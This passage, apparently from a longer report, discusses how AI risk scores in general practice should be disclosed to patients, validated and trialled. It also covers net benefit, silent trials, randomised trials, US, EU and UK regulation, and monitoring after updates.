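Madeira and colleagues propose that clinicians disclose the use of AI when it is material to the patient's consent or trust. By that standard, a GP need not explain every program on her computer, but the woman should have heard about the score because it changed her care. Her GP could have told her that software had detected bloating in her notes and rated her risk of ovarian cancer as very low, and that it could be wrong. The GP could also have offered the blood test as an alternative and asked her to return if the bloating continued.

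This would have respected the woman's choice and might also have caught the error. If she had heard that the software had found only bloating, she could have mentioned her other two symptoms then. A bare statement that "AI helped with your care today" would not have prompted her to do so.

If the practice never calls people in because their scores are low, it cannot inform them in a conversation. They need a general notice that the practice uses software to decide whom to invite, and a way to ask for their score and for a clinician to review it.

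After a late diagnosis, the practice should tell the patient that the score was wrong and how it affected her care. In this example, the same version of the model would have given other women misleadingly low scores. The supplier would need its version records to find them, so that practices could recalculate their risks and contact anyone who still needed a test.

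## What evidence should be required before deployment

Testing can catch many faults in a risk score before any GP relies on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about heart-rhythm drugs, sets out a sequence of tests that would also suit risk scores in general practice. Researchers check a finished model on past records, then run it on current patients without showing clinicians the results. They then let a few clinicians use it, compare it with ordinary care in a randomised trial and keep monitoring it afterwards.

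| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on local records | Whether past patients' scores matched their outcomes | Whether the tool works on live data | TRIPOD-LLM, PROBAST+AI |
| Silent trial | Whether scores are accurate on live records | How clinicians respond to them | None yet |
| Small supervised rollout | How clinicians use the scores | Whether patients' health improves | DECIDE-AI |
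| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Whether a later version works as well | CONSORT-AI |
| Continuing monitoring | Whether something has changed | Often, why it changed | None yet |

Some of these standards list what researchers should report, and others help readers judge a study. None sets how well a tool must perform, so a study can follow one fully and still show that the tool is useless.

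### Validation on local records

Researchers first run the tool on records as they stood on a past date, then compare the scores with what happened next. For a cancer flag, they might use records from January 2025 and count the cancers that doctors diagnosed in the following year. If a formula already predicts the outcome, they should score the same patients with it.

Checking whether a model's risk scores are accurate takes more patients than one practice usually has. To check a stated risk of 10% to within 2 percentage points, researchers need about 860 patients with scores close to 10%. To check a stated risk of 3% to within 1 point, they need about 1,100 with scores close to 3%. Practices would have to pool their records or rely on a regional test.

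Past records can also make a tool look better than it is. A letter referring a patient to a cancer clinic exists only because a GP already suspected cancer, so a model that uses such letters will seem to predict the disease. Stanford HAI recommends checking for such shortcuts in models that simulate patients' futures. It also recommends that developers report results for rare and common events separately, and report how often the model fails to finish a simulation.

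*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes two further problems with language models. The models can give different answers to the same input, so researchers should run each record several times and count the patients whose scores are above the threshold in some runs and below it in others. The test cases may also have been in the model's training data, which is more likely with published case reports than with private GP records.

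TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models in medicine, covers data, models, prompts, code sharing and fairness. Few studies do well on it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies in kidney medicine and found that many left out details of the data or prompts, and few shared code or examined fairness. Of eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, none printed its prompts in full and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. A practice needs the exact prompt to repeat a test, because rewording the prompt can change the results, as it did in the brain haemorrhage study.

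PROBAST+AI helps readers of a prediction model study judge whether the choice of patients, the inputs, the definition of the outcome or the analysis could have biased the result, and whether the study's patients resemble those the reader has in mind.

### Net benefit

Discrimination and calibration do not tell a practice whether acting on a flag does more good than harm. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin proposed as part of decision curve analysis in 2006, puts both on one scale:

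net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician with a 5% threshold accepts 19 needless actions to reach one patient with the disease, so each false positive counts for 1/19 of a true positive. At a 10% threshold, it counts for 1/9.

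The flag in the earlier example found 80 of the 100 patients with a condition and raised 990 false alarms among 10,000 patients. Its net benefit is

at t = 5%: 0.0080 − 0.0990 × 1/19 = +0.0028

at t = 10%: 0.0080 − 0.0990 × 1/9 = −0.0030

For a clinician who would act at a 5% risk, the flag is worth as much as finding 28 cases in 10,000 patients with no false alarms. The same flag is worse than none for a clinician who would act only at 10%. Needless action does more harm in the second case, perhaps because the next step is a risky procedure instead of a blood test.

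A fixed flag is worth using only if the risk threshold for acting is below the flag's positive predictive value, here 7.5%, and above the risk in unflagged patients, about 0.2%. If acting were worthwhile even at 0.2%, the practice should skip the score and act for everyone.

Net benefit also helps to decide how strict a flag should be. The table uses the same score at three cut-offs.

| Specificity | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit, t = 3% | t = 5% | t = 10% |
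|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 990 | +0.0049 | +0.0028 | −0.0030 |
| 95% | 68 | 495 | +0.0053 | +0.0042 | +0.0013 |
| 99% | 42 | 99 | +0.0039 | +0.0037 | +0.0031 |

The AUROC is the same in every row, because the score is the same. The middle version is best at thresholds of 3% and 5%, and the strictest is best at 10%.

The calculation assumes that clinicians act on every flag and that acting helps the patients who have the disease. If clinicians ignored half of the flags at random, the net benefit would halve. The calculation also leaves out the time GPs spend checking flags. Researchers can calculate net benefit from past records in an afternoon, so they have little excuse for reporting only an AUROC in a validation study.

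### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool scores current patients but no clinician sees the results. Researchers store the scores and later compare them with what happened (*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). One children's hospital ran a six-month silent trial, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay in hospital (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). An NHS team ran a silent trial of software that reads chest X-rays, then used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety case (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

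Live records have faults that a tidy set of past records may hide. A hospital letter may reach the practice three weeks late, or arrive as a scan that the model cannot read. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes the general point that running a tool on live records without showing clinicians its output (silent running) reveals the real mix of patients and workflow, which past data may not capture. Researchers can also measure how long the tool takes to answer and how often it scores patients it was not built for.

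The length and size of the trial depend on what the tool does. A trial of an extraction pipeline can be short, because reviewers can check the values it extracts against the record without waiting for anyone to fall ill. If they checked 150 records and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of records contain one. A trial of a flag for ovarian cancer needs far more patients. If 5 in 10,000 women have an undiagnosed cancer, researchers would have to score 200,000 women to include about 100 cases.

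A silent trial cannot run long enough to measure ten-year outcomes. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one of interest. For a cardiovascular score, that could be heart attacks and strokes in the first year. This would reveal a badly wrong score but could not confirm the ten-year percentage.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what to do if the tool flags a patient who seems to be in danger while its scores are hidden from the practice. An independent doctor could review the highest scores and contact the practice when necessary. This would slightly weaken the comparison, because it changes the care of a few patients, but without it a probable cancer could go unreported for six months.

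*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that an earlier review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in how researchers describe them. The legal category of these trials is also uncertain. Governance teams approved the chest X-ray study as a service evaluation, which usually needs less paperwork than research. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, has asked for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026).

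### A small supervised rollout

Next, a few practices use the scores under close supervision. DECIDE-AI, the reporting standard for this stage, focuses on how people use the tool, including whether they trust it too much, how often they override it, how often it declines to answer and how it affects their workday. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that during such a pilot a person approve each action, the software have limited permissions and staff test a fallback in case the software fails.

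For example, five practices could try a cancer flag for three months while researchers record how many flags GPs open, how long they spend on each, how many patients have a test and what GPs do when they disagree with a flag. To find out how many errors the same GPs catch without putting real patients at risk, the researchers could also ask them to work through invented records with deliberately wrong scores.

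A rollout to 300 patients can reveal that a tool is harmful but cannot prove that it is safe. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Practices that volunteer are also likely to be keener and better staffed than average.

### How using a score changes its measured accuracy

Accuracy is easy to interpret in a silent trial, because nobody acts on the scores. Once clinicians act on them, patients' outcomes depend partly on the scores. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a useful score can then seem to get worse and a harmful one can seem to improve.

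Suppose a useful score separates 1,000 patients with a 20% risk of a heart attack from another 1,000 with a 5% risk, and GPs had treated none of them. GPs then start treating everyone in the higher-risk group, which halves that group's risk.

The example of a harmful score comes from van Amsterdam and colleagues, though the numbers here are invented. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with terminal cancer, then decides to stop treating those with the shortest life expectancy to spare them the side effects. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

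| | Useful score: before | After | Harmful score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events per 1,000 in the higher-risk group | 200 | 100 | 600 | 800 |
| Events per 1,000 in the lower-risk group | 50 | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hospital that judged these two scores by their accuracy, as measured by AUROC, would withdraw the useful one. Its AUROC fell because the two groups became more alike, even though it prevented 100 heart attacks. The harmful score led to 200 earlier deaths, and its AUROC rose because the patients predicted to die sooner then did.

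Calibration misleads in a similar way. Patients with a stated risk of 20% now have heart attacks at a rate of 10%, so the useful score appears to overstate their risk twofold. If the developer lowered the stated risk to 10%, the score would understate the risk without treatment, as a model trained on treated patients does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it has not helped anyone, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect.

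The proof covers a simple case, where patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real practices already treat some patients, and their populations change, but the effect should often go in the same direction. When GPs give an effective treatment to high-risk patients, its success tends to lower the AUROC, so the more likely mistake in general practice is to withdraw a good tool. The harmful pattern is more of a danger when staff withhold care because of a poor prognosis.

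Cancer flags are also hard to evaluate because doctors find more cancer in the patients they test more often. Suppose a flag is worthless, so that 1% of both flagged and unflagged patients have an undiagnosed cancer. If GPs test half of the flagged patients and 5% of the others, they will diagnose cancer in 0.5% of the flagged group and 0.05% of the rest. Flagged patients will seem to have ten times the risk. Longer follow-up reduces this error because the missed cancers eventually cause symptoms.

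### The dispute over randomised trials

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which some clinicians get the score and others do not. If patients whose clinicians get the score do better, the score helped, regardless of any change in its AUROC. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other policies and patients' general health may change at the same time.

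The main objection is size. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. When planning their Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues multiplied the total by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and allowed for losing touch with 10% of patients. The table includes both adjustments for three possible effects.

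| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.36% | 0.24% | 109,000 |

The researchers set a target of 9,000 visits, slightly above the first figure. The second row is close to their best estimate of the tool's real effect, so confirming it would have taken about four times as many patients. Independent academics calculated that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

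The other objection is that a larger trial would take a long time. The Kenyan clinics enrolled their patients quickly, in 12 weeks, but at that pace enrolling 109,000 patients would take more than two and a half years. Even with the smaller trial, the journal didn't accept the paper until June 2026, more than ten months after the last patient joined. By then, OpenAI had released several newer models.

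Sceptics of large trials prefer process measures, such as the quality of notes or the share of patients who get the right test, which give an answer within weeks. Agweyu and colleagues think such improvements may eventually lead to better health, and they consider it an open question which main outcome is right for a general-purpose tool in primary care. But in their own results, the notes clearly improved and patients' health did not, which shows the weakness of relying on process measures alone.

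The two sides are closer than this suggests, since neither requires a new trial that records thousands of deaths for every piece of software. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would accept smaller clinical studies where a cluster trial is not feasible. *AI as an intervention* also insists on patients' outcomes as the goal, but argues that because randomised trials are expensive, developers should first use silent trials and past data to choose the best candidate.

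A sensible rule would base the evidence required on how firmly earlier research links the change in care to better health. For a pipeline that calculates QRISK3, both sides could reasonably accept a trial that counts how many eligible patients start a statin and still take it a year later, because statins are already known to prevent heart attacks. For a cancer flag, stage at diagnosis is a fair early result, provided that the researchers go on to measure survival. A tool that selects patients for extra care to prevent emergency admissions needs a trial that counts admissions, because PRISM ranked patients well but did not reduce admissions.

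Health services could also make trials cheaper. They rarely install software everywhere at once, so they could choose at random which practices get it first and take the outcomes from routine records. A hundred practices with 10,000 patients each would cover a million people, and researchers wouldn't need to contact any of them for follow-up. The comparison would end when the last practices got the software, so this design suits outcomes that appear within a year or two.

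Such a trial can also cope with a changing model if it tests the whole service instead of one version. The protocol would fix the inputs, the threshold, what the GP sees and the checks that every update must pass. CONSORT-AI, the reporting standard for AI trials, supports this by adding 11 items to the usual list, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. They include the required inputs, how people work with the system and how the researchers handled errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed the standard, naming the GPT-4o release and its settings and publishing the full prompt. They also reported that a configuration error had briefly given some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

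### What regulators ask for

Rules in the United States require less than this whole sequence. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional review the basis of its advice. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency deleted this statement in January 2026.

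In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA says that software giving a single specific output still fails the third condition for exemption. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Gonzalez and Newberger note that this approach leaves the FDA free to change its mind.

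Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is still a regulated device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that it fails the fourth condition because a clinician would have no time to review the reasoning. The FDA does not specify a cutoff between 24 hours and ten years. It also continues to regulate software that advises patients directly, raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings.

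The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for and what inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how it works, what data it was developed from and how well it did in validation studies. It also recommends that the output show when an input is missing. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition because its developer does not tell clinicians which inputs the software used, whether the test data were independent or what most influenced the advice.

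An extraction pipeline that shows its inputs and uses a published formula could meet these conditions fairly easily. They would be harder to meet with a direct estimate from a general-purpose model, because nobody can say which facts determined the number and there may be no validation study to describe. *FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, advises makers of tools based on language models to consider whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice if the training data are not accessible.

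Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McDermott describes a more hands-off approach, while Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that inadequately validated risk scores could endanger patients. That worry is justified, because a company that decides its own product qualifies under the guidance can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence. The agency's recommendations concern what the developer discloses, and none requires a silent trial or proof that patients benefit.

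By contrast, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, so an independent body must assess the maker's evidence before sale. The maker must also monitor the product afterwards. These rules do not guarantee that the evidence is strong or public. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* searched for published studies of AI products for eye images in Europe, Australia and America. For several products, the best evidence it found was a test on past images, and for at least one it found no published studies.

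In the UK, makers can declare much of their AI software to be Class I, the lowest risk category, so regulators know little about its risks and benefits. HTN reports that the National Commission wants closer oversight of some of these products. In the commission's research, 61% of respondents thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Its main proposal is staged authorisation, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, in organisations that had shown they were ready, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well.

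Of the three systems, this one is closest to the sequence of tests above, and it allows for evidence that can come only from real use. A trial period is safe only if a model can fail it, so the regulator would need to state in advance which results would end the trial. A small practice may also lack the staff to supervise a new model. The proposals are not yet law.

### Monitoring, and testing again after an update

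The Commission also recommends continuous monitoring while a product is in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise earlier plans by American and European regulators for focusing on predictive accuracy, which can mislead once clinicians act on a score. A practice or its supplier should also track what clinicians do and how patients fare, including the share of patients flagged each week, the share of flags that lead to a test or treatment, and the results. Reviewers should regularly check a random sample of records, including some without a flag.

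If a practice usually gets 20 flags a week and suddenly gets 60, the jump gives an early warning that something has changed, before anyone knows the outcomes. A slow loss of accuracy is harder to see. The health service could keep measuring accuracy by leaving the scores hidden in a few randomly chosen practices, as in a silent trial, though this would become hard to defend once a trial had shown that the scores help patients.

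Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to switch the tool off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about ownership, reporting and retirement of models, but little evidence of how organisations do these things.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises organisations to consider retesting after a change to the model, prompt, instructions, knowledge sources, interface or permissions. The paper rightly includes changes beyond the model, but repeating every test after every change would be impractical. The amount of testing could depend on what changed.

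| Change | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout on the screen | A check with a few GPs that they still understand the score |
| Threshold | New estimates of net benefit and workload from existing data |
| Model, prompt or reference documents | A comparison with the old version on a fixed set of records, then a short silent run |
| New outcome or new group of patients | The whole sequence, starting with local records |

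A language model can score the same record differently on different runs, so the comparison of versions has to allow for this variation. Suppose the old version, run twice on 10,000 records, flags 40 patients on one run but not the other. If the new version differs from the old one on about 40 patients, the update has probably changed little. If it differs on 300, clinicians should review those 300 records and work out which version was right. The supplier should not see the records in advance, or it could adjust the model to suit them.

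An update should require a new randomised trial only if it is likely to change what clinicians do, for example by doubling the number of flags or recommending treatments as well as giving risk scores. If an update improves how the model extracts information from letters but leaves the risk formula unchanged, the earlier trial is sufficient.

Regulators are moving towards approving some changes in advance. The FDA's principles for "predetermined change control plans" let a maker describe future updates, and how it will check them, when it first applies for approval. The UK Commission wants a similar mechanism. Both mechanisms depend on the supplier announcing each change. To detect unannounced changes, a practice can send the same few hundred invented records to the tool every week and investigate when the answers shift.
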